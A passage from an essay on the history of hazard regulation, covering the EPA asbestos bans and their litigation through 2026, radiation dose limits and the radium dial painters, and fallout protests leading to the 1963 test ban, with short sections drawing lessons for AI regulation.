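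Rothschild argues that EPA could have justified the ban with information it already had, although many people concluded from the case that no agency could satisfy a law with such a demanding cost test. In her account, the officials in charge did not want economics to drive the decision and chose not to put a money value on the lives. Her argument is persuasive for the rule as a whole, which cost only a few million dollars per life even with the later years left out. It is less persuasive for pipe, where the ban would still cost $9–15 million per life even counting five times as many lives. Better accounting would also not have supplied the comparison with milder rules or the study of brakes that EPA lacked.

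The judges sent the rule back to EPA for reconsideration, and only the bans on new uses and on products already off the market in July 1989 survived. EPA could have tried again, perhaps starting with brakes on new cars, where Smith thought a ban looked reasonable, but it did not. *Scientific American* blames this at least as much on the political mood of the 1990s, when industry groups campaigned against regulation, as on the court. EPA did not use this power to ban any existing chemical for the next 25 years.

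### The second ban

In the meantime, states had passed more than 1,100 laws on chemical hazards by the 2010s, and manufacturers facing many different standards began asking Congress for a single national one. This gave the two parties something to trade. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and barred EPA from considering cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, though EPA must still consider costs and alternatives when it chooses what to do about the risk. In return, Democrats accepted wider federal power to override state rules. The historian David Rosner, who testifies for plaintiffs in asbestos cases, explained in the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Deregulating Safety* that the new law gave EPA three years to evaluate asbestos and two more to act if the risk proved unreasonable.

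EPA missed its deadlines. It finished evaluating chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported, in December 2020 and banned the remaining known uses in March 2024. These included brake blocks for oil rigs, replacement car brakes, gaskets, and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. Companies got between a few months and several years to stop. The rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

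Chemical companies sued because they thought the rule went too far, and unions and health groups sued because they thought it left too many people exposed. In February 2025 the court paused the case so that EPA's leaders under the new administration could review the rule, according to HarrisMartin's *5th Circuit Grants Motion to Hold in Abeyance Petition*. In June EPA told the court that parts of the ban might go further than necessary and that it would spend about 30 months rewriting them. Three weeks later, after protests from opponents of asbestos, EPA dropped the plan and said it would defend the rule, as the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* reported. EPA now argued that the rule did too little to protect chemical workers.

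The lawsuits went to the Fifth Circuit, the court that had struck down the first ban. According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the groups suing, the government's lawyer told the judges at the June 2026 hearing that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was hard to see what the agency could ban.

On 19 November 2026 the judges dismissed every challenge without answering that question, because nobody had proved "standing", meaning a concrete injury that gives a person or group the right to sue. Engelhardt (2026) wrote the opinion in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* for a panel that had raised the issue itself a few days before the hearing. The chemical associations had not shown which of their members the rule harmed. Olin, a company that the rule regulated directly, had withdrawn in May. The steelworkers' union described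 thousands of exposed workers without naming one, as Gelman (2026) recounts in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*. Firefighters cited a mesothelioma rate twice that of the general population, but the judges considered the firefighters' own future harm too speculative.

As of December 2026, the ban is in force and its phase-out dates still apply. Gelman, a lawyer for injured workers, calls it the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. The losing parties still have time to petition the Supreme Court, and EPA could propose changes again.

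No court has decided whether EPA proved its case, and a decision two months earlier suggests that it might have struggled to do so. On 15 September another panel of the Fifth Circuit threw out EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers. That was the first appeal ruling on a rule of this kind under the amended act, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA*. The judges held that EPA must assess each use of a chemical separately, that it could not assume workers go without protective equipment where it is common, and that it had not seriously examined alternatives to a near-total ban. EPA evaluated chrysotile before it adopted its policy of judging a chemical as a whole, so the asbestos rule may be less open to challenge on the first point. The other two could still matter if somebody with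 standing brings a case.

### How much did the rules reduce asbestos use?

American asbestos consumption peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1973, according to the US Geological Survey. It had fallen to about 360,000 tonnes by 1980, before EPA had proposed a ban, and to under 50,000 by 1990, when the first stage of the original ban took effect. More than nine-tenths of the fall therefore came before any general ban. Consumption did not recover after the court struck the ban down, and by the early 2020s it had dropped to a few hundred tonnes a year.

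Something other than the bans must explain most of this decline. OSHA cut its exposure limit sharply between 1971 and 1976, which made asbestos more expensive to handle. Over the same years, injured workers began to win lawsuits against manufacturers, and substitutes improved. All three would produce the same downward curve, so the totals cannot show which was responsible. EPA's long preparations probably contributed too, since a company that expects a ban in ten years has a reason to redesign its products now. Carmakers had switched nearly all new vehicles to asbestos-free disc brakes by the time EPA issued the 1989 rule, four years before the deadline for brakes.

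The 2024 ban covered uses that had continued despite all of these pressures, such as diaphragms in chlorine plants. This rule does seem to have changed what companies did. In May 2026 the chemical associations dropped one of the claims in their lawsuit because their members were already complying with the requirement at issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026).

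The ban's timing also limits how much harm the 1991 ruling can have done. EPA expected the first ban to save 148 or 202 lives over thirteen years. Even if the true figure was several times higher, it would be far below the roughly 40,000 deaths a year that researchers now attribute to workplace asbestos exposure in the United States. Given the latency, most of those people inhaled the dust decades ago, many of them before 1976. Limiting the dust early would have saved far more people than banning asbestos after its market had shrunk.

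### The standard of proof, and a law on AI

How much evidence EPA needs before it can act depends on the wording of the statute. In August 2026 a different appeal court, in Washington, upheld an EPA decision on two of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS. The law in that case covers any substance that "may present substantial danger", and the judges took this to mean that serious harm must be scientifically possible, according to the National Law Review's *EPA's PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay*. EPA lost the asbestos case in 1991 even though it had shown far more than a possibility of harm, with more than a hundred studies, many of them of exposed workers. The comparison is imperfect because the PFAS decision makes companies pay for cleaning up pollution and doesn't ban anything.

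If a law on AI copied the 1976 act, a regulator would have to prove an unreasonable risk and then show that no milder measure would be enough. For harm from ordinary use, it would have to count injuries and estimate how far warnings, age limits or compulsory tests would reduce them. It would also have to ask which system people would switch to if it restricted one, and whether that system was any safer. These questions are sensible but take time to answer. Even without the political delays, EPA needed about three years for asbestos. Asbestos stayed the same while officials studied it, but an AI developer may replace its product in that time.

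A loss of control over AI would raise a harder problem, because nobody can count deaths from a disaster that has not happened. A hypothetical rule costing $1 billion would have to save about 185 lives to match $5.4 million per life, the highest figure for the asbestos rule as a whole. If the disaster would kill a million people, the rule would meet that standard by lowering the probability of the disaster by 1 in 5,400. No test of an AI system can measure a change that small. Almost the whole benefit would therefore be unquantified, and Smith had allowed unquantified benefits to decide only close cases.

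This doesn't mean that an AI law should drop the cost test. Smith pointed out that banning almost any product would make the world a little safer. If an agency had to show only some reduction in risk, it could ban nearly anything. The money for a ban on asbestos shingles, at $72 million or more per life saved, could have protected more people elsewhere. The 2016 compromise is one way to consider both risk and cost, since it leaves cost out of the decision about risk but includes it in the choice of measure. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recommends the same separation for AI, so that officials cannot present a decision to accept a risk as a scientific finding. The essay also repeats the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's complaint that ever more refined calculation could become a permanent excuse for delay.

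Separating the two steps does not settle what a regulator may assume when evidence is missing, and the essay argues that whoever controls those assumptions controls the conclusion. In the methylene chloride case, EPA assumed that workers might not wear protective equipment, and the judges ruled that the act did not allow that assumption. An AI regulator would face similar choices, such as whether to assume that some users will get around a system's safeguards. Legislators who want to let it act on that assumption before anyone has measured how often this happens would be wise to write the permission into the law.

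## Radiation doses: from injured workers to legal limits

Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and reports of injuries appeared within a year. Thomas Edison noticed harm to eyes and skin in 1896 and warned against overexposure. His assistant, Clarence Dally, developed severe burns, lost an arm and died in 1904. *Radiation*, Lambert's chapter in the same European Environment Agency collection, also describes an American physicist who deliberately held his little finger in the beam over several days and badly damaged it.

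Proposals for control came quickly too. In 1899 John Dennis, a New York journalist, campaigned for the state to license radiographers. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging doctors to keep exposure as low as possible. He had no unit of dose, so he suggested that shielding was good enough if a photographic plate outside the X-ray tube stayed clear for seven minutes.

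The German Radiological Society published the first protection rules, which were voluntary, in 1913. A British committee formed in 1921 after the radiologist Ironside Bruce died of a disease that colleagues blamed on his work. Its advice was also voluntary. The forerunner of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) was formed in 1928, and in the same year scientists adopted a common unit of exposure, the roentgen.

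The first limits were meant to prevent burns. In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed that workers could tolerate a hundredth of the skin-reddening dose each month. Lambert converts this to roughly 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times the limit he gives for workers today. The people who set limits in these years seem not to have allowed for cancers that appear decades after exposure.

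### The radium dial painters

In 1913 Sabin von Sochocky, a doctor in New York, mixed radium with zinc sulphide to make a paint that glowed continuously. His company, later called the US Radium Corporation, employed as many as 250 young women, some only 15, to paint watch and instrument dials in Orange, New Jersey. To paint fine numerals, they shaped the brush to a point with their lips, swallowing a little paint each time.

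Frederick Flinn, a Columbia University professor whom the company hired, estimated that a painter who pointed her brush with her lips could have swallowed 500 milligrams of paint a day. He based this on the cloths used in a week at a factory where painters pointed their brushes with cloth instead. Figures in *Radium in Humans*, Rowland's history for Argonne National Laboratory, imply that this much paint contained between 2.5 and 17 microcuries of radium, depending on the recipe. A microcurie is the radioactivity of about a millionth of a gram of radium.

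A later experiment with volunteers found that the gut absorbs about a fifth of the radium in such paint. So even by the lowest estimate, about half a microcurie could enter a painter's blood every day. The body gets rid of most of it, but radium behaves chemically like calcium, so some settles in the bones and irradiates them for the rest of the person's life.

The company's scientists knew that radium outside the body was dangerous. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist, joined in 1920 from the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory. She later testified that staff there learned about the hazard and worked with forceps and shields. But many experts thought swallowing radium was harmless or even healthy. According to *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022), the American Medical Association approved radium medicines until 1932, and a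 chemist who advised the company had swallowed radium himself.

Managers could therefore plausibly have believed in 1917 that the paint was safe. By mid-1924 they had good reason to doubt it. A dental firm had told them about sick employees, and Cecil Drinker of Harvard, who inspected the plant at their request, reported in June that radium looked suspicious. The company told painters to stop using their lips, but it also asked Drinker's team to delay publication. It then hired Flinn, who declared in 1926 that the industry posed no hazard. He changed his mind after a painter from a Connecticut clock factory broke her thigh bone without falling. She died in 1927, after measurements had shown about 100 microcuries of radium in her body.

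Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, had already found the cause. In June 1925 he examined the body of the company's chemist, Edwin Leman, and found raised levels of radium in several organs. He and von Sochocky then tested Sarah Maillefer, a dying painter. They held an electroscope, whose thin metal leaf moves faster when radiation is present, above her chest. They also tested her breath for radon, the gas radium gives off as it decays. After her death, Martland reduced samples of her bones to ash and measured the radium in them.

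The first victims developed anaemia and decaying jaws, mostly within five to ten years of starting work. Bone cancers came later, often after years of good health. By 1931 Martland had found them in five of 18 dead workers from the Orange plant, far too many to be chance for such a rare disease.

### The lawsuit

In 1927 the lawyer Raymond Berry sued the company on behalf of Grace Fryer and four other former painters. The company's president later claimed that the company had "a perfect defense", because the time limit for claims had passed and it had not been negligent. Such time limits favour the employer when a disease takes years to appear, as Britain's asbestos scheme also showed.

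Hughes testified in April 1928 that the women's breath made the leaf of an electroscope move at least twice as fast as normal. The company's lawyer made her admit that she was a housewife who had not worked in a laboratory for five years. His experts had just tested the women and reported no radioactivity. Hughes then had each woman breathe over a clean zinc sulphide screen in the dark, and under a microscope she saw flashes from radioactive decay for all five.

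When the company asked for a delay, newspapers accused it of waiting for the women to die. The two sides settled on 4 June 1928. Each woman received $10,000 plus $600 a year, and the company admitted no liability. When it settled a later claim, the company had Berry agree not to represent any more dial painters against it.

The most effective protection was probably the end of lip-pointing, a change that began before the settlement. A federal report in 1929 counted 23 deaths from radioactive materials and 19 living people with the disease. Of these 42 people, 33 were dial painters, all of whom had pointed their brushes with their lips. Argonne National Laboratory later traced more than 4,000 employees of the industry and knew of no radium-induced cancer in anyone who started after 1925. But a survey in 1929–30 still found 3.5 micrograms of radium in the body of one worker who had started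 after 1926.

By 1940 the physicist Robley Evans had developed a reliable way to measure radium in living people, and scientists had results for 27 people. Seven had 0.5 microcuries or less and no symptoms. The other 20 had between 1.2 and 23 microcuries, and all were ill. In 1941 a committee of nine, including Evans, Martland and Flinn, set a maximum of 0.1 microcuries. Coursey reports that they chose a level they would accept for their own wives and daughters but left this reasoning out of the published guidance.

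The sample of 27 people was small and probably biased, because sick workers were easier to find. That bias would make radium look more dangerous than it is, so it made the limit safer. The safety margin was also larger than it appeared, because the 27 had carried radium for many years and had lost most of what they first took in, whereas new workers were never to exceed the limit. The hundreds of new dial workers hired during the Second World War absorbed no more radium than those hired just before them.

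### A straight line down to zero

The radium limit assumed that a small enough amount was harmless. Experts meeting in Canada in 1949 dropped that assumption for radiation in general and concluded that any dose might carry some risk. Regulators express this as the linear no-threshold model:

extra risk of fatal cancer = coefficient × dose

The ICRP's coefficient is about 5 per cent per sievert, which is the same as ARPANSA's 1 in 20,000 per millisievert. Someone who receives 10 millisieverts a year for 30 years accumulates 0.3 sieverts. This raises their chance of dying of cancer by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points, for example from 25 per cent to 26.5 per cent.

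The formula also implies that only the total dose matters, however many people share it. If 1,000 people receive 100 millisieverts each, it predicts five deaths. If 100 million people receive 0.001 millisieverts each, it also predicts five, although everyone receives that much from natural sources in about four hours. The ICRP's 2007 recommendations warn against the second kind of calculation. Nobody has measured the coefficient at such low doses, so the predicted death toll looks exact but rests on an untested assumption.

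Critics can reply that deaths nobody can identify are still deaths, and that the ICRP trusts the formula enough to base limits on it. But a cautious assumption can be sensible for setting a limit and still predict poorly. The ICRP does accept total dose for comparing options. British advisers used it in 1990 to show that better techniques could remove nearly half of the 16,000 person-sieverts that patients received each year from medical examinations.

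### ALARA and the falling limits

If no dose is free of risk, keeping below a limit is not enough. The 1949 meeting recommended keeping exposures "as low as practicable", and since 1977 the ICRP has recommended keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable", taking social and economic factors into account. This rule, known as ALARA, applies below the legal limit. The ICRP also says that any use of radiation must do more good than harm.

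What counts as reasonable depends on cost. Suppose a £10,000 shield lasts 20 years and spares ten workers 5 millisieverts a year each. It prevents one sievert of exposure in total, or 0.05 of a death, at a cost of £200,000 per life saved. A second £10,000 shield that prevents a hundredth as much would cost £20 million per life saved, and few regulators would insist on it. Both figures depend on the linear model, and if doses this low did no harm, neither shield would save any lives.

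The limits themselves also fell. The table gives the main steps in approximate modern units. Apart from Mutscheller's proposal, the figures are ICRP recommendations.

| Year | Workers (millisieverts a year) | Public (millisieverts a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 (Mutscheller) | 700 | none |
| 1950 | 150 | none |
| 1958 | 50 | 5 |
| 1990 | 20, averaged over five years | 1 |

The 1990 cut followed new evidence that the cancer risk was four to five times higher than the ICRP had thought in 1977. The limit for workers fell only by a factor of 2.5, so the estimated risk at the limit rose. Governments decide whether to make the recommendations law. The European Union adopted the 1990 figure for workers, while the United States kept the earlier limit of 50 millisieverts a year.

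### The dispute over low doses

The coefficient comes mainly from survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Ozasa and colleagues (2012) analysed deaths among about 87,000 survivors and looked for a threshold dose for solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and similar tissues). Their best estimate of this threshold was zero. But the survivors received most of their dose in an instant, whereas nuclear workers accumulate theirs over years, which gives cells time to repair some of the damage.

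Nuclear workers provide a more direct test. Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 of them in France, Britain and the United States. The death rate from solid cancers rose by about 52 per cent per gray, which would mean about 1 per cent for someone who received a total of 0.02 gray. Among workers who received less than 0.1 gray, the estimated increase per gray was about twice as large, though less certain. Smoking or asbestos exposure could have produced a false link, but leaving out cancers of the lung and its lining changed the result only modestly.

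Some of the best evidence for a threshold comes from the dial painters. According to Argonne National Laboratory, bone cancer seemed very unlikely in women who had absorbed less than 100 microcuries of radium into the blood. Above that level, the risk rose with the square or cube of the intake. Rowland thought the most important finding might be that the great majority of people exposed to radium suffered no recognisable harm. Supporters of a threshold also argue that cells may repair all the damage from small doses spread over time.

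However, finding no tumours in a small group cannot rule out a small risk. If none of 1,000 people develop tumours, the true risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The results also may not apply to gamma rays from outside the body, because radium irradiates bone from inside with alpha particles, which do their damage over very short distances.

The study of nuclear workers makes it hard to defend a threshold for solid cancers above about 0.1 gray. At doses of a few millisieverts, no existing study can distinguish a linear increase in risk from a shallow curve or from no effect. Using the linear model at these doses is a policy choice, and in 2025 the US government began to reconsider both the model and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

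### Why limits came sooner than for asbestos

Britain had asbestos dust rules in 1931 but no general radiation regulations until 1961. Scientists were proposing numerical limits for radiation in the 1920s, however, while Britain had none for asbestos until 1969.

Part of the explanation is that Martland could detect radium in a living woman's breath, whereas factory inspectors had no instrument for checking the asbestos "dust datum". The experts who wrote the radiation rules were also partly protecting themselves. By 1934 reports had linked the deaths of more than 200 radiologists to radiation, and von Sochocky himself had died in 1928. Finally, telling painters to keep brushes out of their mouths cost far less than ventilating a factory.

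The early, visible injuries probably mattered most, because responses were much slower where radiation caused only delayed harm. In the 1940s and 1950s American shoe shops used X-ray machines to fit children's shoes. Doctors used X-rays to remove the hair of children with ringworm, many of whom later developed cancer. In 1958 the epidemiologist Alice Stewart reported that X-raying pregnant women could cause leukaemia in their children, but most experts did not accept this until the 1970s. Richard Doll later estimated that such X-rays had caused about 5 per cent of childhood cancers, or some 75 cases a year in Britain. Fallout from nuclear tests became a public controversy in the 1950s, but the ICRP took no position on it.

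### Does AI have anything like a dose?

The closest candidate for an AI equivalent of radiation dose is the computing power used to train a system, which developers can count. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only to pick out models for closer examination. They think a model's capabilities are a better guide. Several AI companies have defined capabilities that trigger extra safeguards.

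Researchers can convert sieverts into expected deaths because they have studied people who received known doses. But nobody knows how much more likely a disaster becomes when an AI developer uses ten times the computing power, or when a model does better on a test of biological knowledge.

Some proposals would therefore regulate the risk itself. *Taking control* (2023) recommended prohibiting AI development above a certain level of computing power unless the developer could show it was safe. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) would have a regulator set a maximum probability for each type of harm and require developers to prove that the risk stays below it. Its illustrative maximum is 1 in 100,000 for loss of control and for AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Developers could support their case with tests of the system's behaviour,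 studies of its internal workings and training, and evidence about their own security and emergency plans. This would put the burden of proof on the company, the opposite of what the US chemicals law of 1976 did for asbestos.

These figures are given without a time period or any indication of whether they apply to one model or to a whole company. American aviation rules, by contrast, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. If each new model carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, 1,000 models would together carry a risk of about 1 per cent.

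Nuclear thresholds are also easy to misread. The US standard for risk near a reactor is 0.1 per cent of the other risks that Americans already face, as Wasil and colleagues point out. An American's chance of dying of cancer in a given year is about 2 in 1,000, so for cancer the standard is roughly 2 in a million a year. *Taking control* instead describes the standard as a 0.1 per cent chance that a reactor raises cancer risk nearby.

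Koessler and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on such numbers yet. Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend using risk thresholds to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous without safeguards, then basing decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. Radiation protection works similarly, since regulators choose a tolerable risk and inspectors check doses. But the ICRP can use its coefficient to convert a tolerable risk into a dose limit, while AI regulators would have to rely largely on judgement to convert one into a capability threshold.

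Deaths and financial losses can serve as units for harm from both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the claim that AI risk has no agreed unit is only partly true. But inspectors have no quantity they can measure beforehand that reliably predicts such harm. Researchers might eventually find one for harm from ordinary use by counting injuries, but they have no cases of catastrophic loss of control to count, whereas the 1941 committee had evidence from at least 27 people.

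In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that discovering why a nuclear policy would not suit AI is useful in itself. The history of radiation safety also suggests what regulators can do before they can measure a risk. Rollins tested his shielding before the roentgen existed, and telling dial painters to keep brushes out of their mouths required no risk coefficient. An AI regulator could require developers to test systems before release and protect them from theft. Inspectors could check both without estimating any risk, but as with Britain's 1931 asbestos rules, they might not find out for years whether the requirements were strict enough.

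## Nuclear fallout: how protest contributed to the 1963 test ban

Dial painters and radiologists were exposed to radiation at work, but from 1945 nuclear weapons tests exposed almost everyone to a little of it through rain and food. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the open air. Campaigners have claimed much of the credit, and declassified records make it possible to check how much they deserve.

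### From the bomb to the bones

A nuclear explosion splits atoms of uranium or plutonium into lighter, radioactive ones. These rise with the mushroom cloud and return to earth in dust or rain, which is called fallout. Explosions at ground level produce the worst fallout, because the fireball sucks up soil that carries the radioactive material back down nearby. The largest test in history, a Soviet bomb of 50 megatons (equal to 50 million tons of TNT), produced much less fallout than an American one of 15 megatons, because its fireball never touched the ground.

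Scientists worried most about strontium-90, which decays slowly and, like radium, is chemically similar to calcium. It settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. The strontium then lodged in their growing bones and teeth.

### Castle Bravo

The 15-megaton test, Castle Bravo, took place on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed as a United Nations trust territory. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the planners had expected 6 megatons. Heavy fallout landed on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll 110 miles away. The Americans evacuated 236 islanders, but only after two days.

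The government had hoped to keep the details secret, but on 14 March a Japanese tuna boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* or *Lucky Dragon*, returned to port with 23 contaminated crewmen. The boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, although Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency responsible for nuclear weapons, claimed it had been inside. The US Navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect anyone's health. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, more than 70 times the maximum that the AEC allowed its own staff.

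One of the crew, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver disease, which the radiation may have made worse. The United States gave his widow about $2,800 and paid Japan $2 million for its losses. The islanders got nothing for their exposure until the mid-1960s.

Japanese officials tried to calm shoppers by checking tuna against the strictest available standard. In *Political Fallout*, the historian Higuchi shows that this led inspectors to find more contaminated fish, and the country panicked. Housewives led the protest movement that followed. Abroad, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing.

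### The reassurances and the petition

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the AEC denied that the tests harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics. In private its staff were less confident. In November 1954 the head of its biology and medicine division reported that the Castle tests had given everyone in the United States a thyroid dose of roughly 0.01 gray, and he advised against drinking milk from heavily contaminated areas. Meanwhile, a secret AEC programme, Project Sunshine, was measuring strontium-90 in more than 1,500 samples of human tissue. Many of the samples came from dead children whose parents had not consented, according to *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021).

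Scientists outside the AEC began to disagree in public. In June 1956 an American and a British expert committee were similarly reassuring about genetic damage but differed sharply on whether strontium-90 would cause cancer. The chemist Linus Pauling started a petition for an international agreement to end testing and presented it to the United Nations in January 1958 with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. He estimated that the tests up to 1958 would eventually cause serious birth defects in about 1 million children and 2 million deaths before or soon after birth, according to History News Network's *Children’s Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* (2021). The physicist Edward Teller, who had led the development of the hydrogen bomb, replied in *Life* magazine that radiation from testing might even "be helpful".

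Estimates like Pauling's apply the linear no-threshold model to the world's population, which turns a tiny risk for each person into a large total. Officials could therefore stress the individual risk while Pauling stressed the total, and both could have their arithmetic right.

The death toll is still uncertain. Burr and Montford cite a tentative official estimate of more than 11,000 American deaths from cancer. The economist Keith Meyers used records of radioactive iodine that the Nevada tests left in milk, and estimated between 395,000 and 695,000 excess American deaths from all causes.

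The protest soon spread beyond scientists. In November 1957 the newly formed National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) called for an immediate halt to testing in a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. Women Strike for Peace asked American women to leave their homes and jobs for a day on 1 November, two days after the 50-megaton Soviet test. The organisers estimated that 50,000 took part, in about 60 cities. Campaigners in these years talked above all about children and contaminated milk.

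### The Baby Tooth Survey

In August 1958 the biologist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal *Nature* that health agencies everywhere should collect children's milk teeth and measure their radioactivity. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents in St Louis, Missouri, took up the idea in December. Official figures had already suggested that their region was a hot spot for fallout. More than half of the committee's 185 founding members were women, according to Missouri Encyclopedia.

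The physician Louise Reiss ran the survey. Volunteers collected teeth through schools, churches, dentists and scout groups, and children's television programmes advertised the survey. Parents sent each tooth with a card giving the child's details. Every donor received a button with the words "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Reiss's team collected almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and about 320,000 in total by 1970.

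A baby tooth takes up most of its strontium-90 late in pregnancy and in early infancy, so the child's date of birth shows roughly when the exposure happened. Volunteers sorted the teeth by birth date, place, type of tooth, and whether the child had been breastfed or bottle-fed, so that a change in feeding, for example, would not be mistaken for a change in fallout. The chemist Harold Rosenthal's laboratory could not measure single teeth accurately, so it crushed each group of teeth together and compared the amount of strontium-90 with the amount of calcium.

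| Published | Births compared | Rise in strontium-90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Late 1951 and late 1954 | About 3 times (0.188 to 0.588 picocuries per gram of calcium) |
| 1963 | 1951 and 1957 | 7 times |
| 1969 | 1950 and 1963 | 20 to 80 times |

Children start losing their front teeth at about six, so when the Senate debated the treaty in August 1963, the collected teeth could show exposure only up to about 1957. Fallout from the heavy testing of 1961 and 1962 was in teeth that toddlers had not yet lost. Missouri Encyclopedia reports that in 1963 the survey announced a thirtyfold rise since 1951, which is hard to reconcile with the sevenfold rise in the published figures.

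The survey measured exposure, not illness. Its organisers wanted to follow the children's health for 10 to 15 years but never did. In 2011 Mangano and a colleague reported that the teeth of 20 donors who had died of cancer by the age of 50 contained more than twice as much strontium-90 as those of 40 healthy donors. The sample was very small, and nobody has repeated the study.

### Why it mattered that parents took part

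Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped lead the campaign, thought that informed letters from parents had won over the Senate. In his account, senators were impressed less by the writers' fear than by their ability to spell strontium-90 and explain why it was dangerous. Parents who had sent a tooth to the survey had a reason to learn this, and could write about the strontium-90 in their own children's bodies.

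The survey also gave people a source of facts that the AEC did not control, although another federal agency, the Public Health Service, helped pay for it. Officials could not plausibly deny that the strontium was present, though they could still argue that the amounts were harmless. Higuchi describes a similar effect in Minnesota and Wales, where residents tested local food themselves and found unusually contaminated wheat and milk. Officials there had to admit that they had too little scientific evidence for their assurances of safety.

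The tooth survey plausibly had some influence on President John F. Kennedy, but the evidence does not show that it persuaded him to sign the treaty, as The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) claims it ultimately did. Kennedy received the results through his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and was worried about fallout. When an adviser explained that rain brought it down, Kennedy looked out of the window and asked whether it was in the rain outside. But Eric Reiss, Louise's husband, did not testify to the Senate until August 1963, after the three governments had signed. Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey also helped to bring about the 1958 halt in testing, but it cannot have done so, because President Dwight Eisenhower announced the halt four months before the survey began.

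### What the treaty banned

The Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. It did not limit the number or power of weapons a country could build. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the required two-thirds majority.

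### Why governments agreed in 1963

The historian Wittner argues in *Looking Back* that public concern was a key factor in the 1958 halt and that the movement was also crucial to the treaty. Several officials agreed. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC from 1961, attributed the treaty to "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements around the world. History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* recounts that Wiesner gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling most of the credit for moving Kennedy toward the treaty.

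Declassified records show how much public opinion worried the government. In May 1954 Eisenhower complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth the country's "moral isolation". Both men were at least as concerned about America's image abroad as about radioactive strontium in milk.

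Public pressure helped to start the negotiations, but they produced no treaty for nearly five years. The main obstacle was detection. In 1958 experts from both sides concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton. Underground tests were harder to identify because they could look like small earthquakes. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, at first about 20 times a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three visits a year, and he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The Americans asked for so many visits partly because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret that the error went undiscovered for years.

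Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. This explains why the treaty was limited but not why it was agreed in 1963, because Eisenhower had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959. Khrushchev rejected that proposal and continued to reject a limited ban until late spring 1963. Any account of the timing therefore has to explain why he changed his mind.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both leaders more interested in a treaty, though the talks stalled over inspections again early the next year. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. In April 1963 he persuaded Khrushchev that their dispute over the number of inspections was an honest misunderstanding, and he then urged Kennedy to make a speech about peace.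 Kennedy gave the speech in June, and Khrushchev called it the best by an American president since Roosevelt. Negotiators in Moscow then agreed on the treaty in only 12 days.

Concerns about China also contributed to the treaty. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he was especially anxious about China. His negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate the Chinese, with whom he was quarrelling.

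The military also had to accept the result. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, insisted on testing "in all environments". By August they supported the treaty, on conditions that included continued underground testing. Higuchi found that American opponents of arms control had developed underground testing to contain fallout without giving up tests, and Soviet scientists had developed their own techniques.

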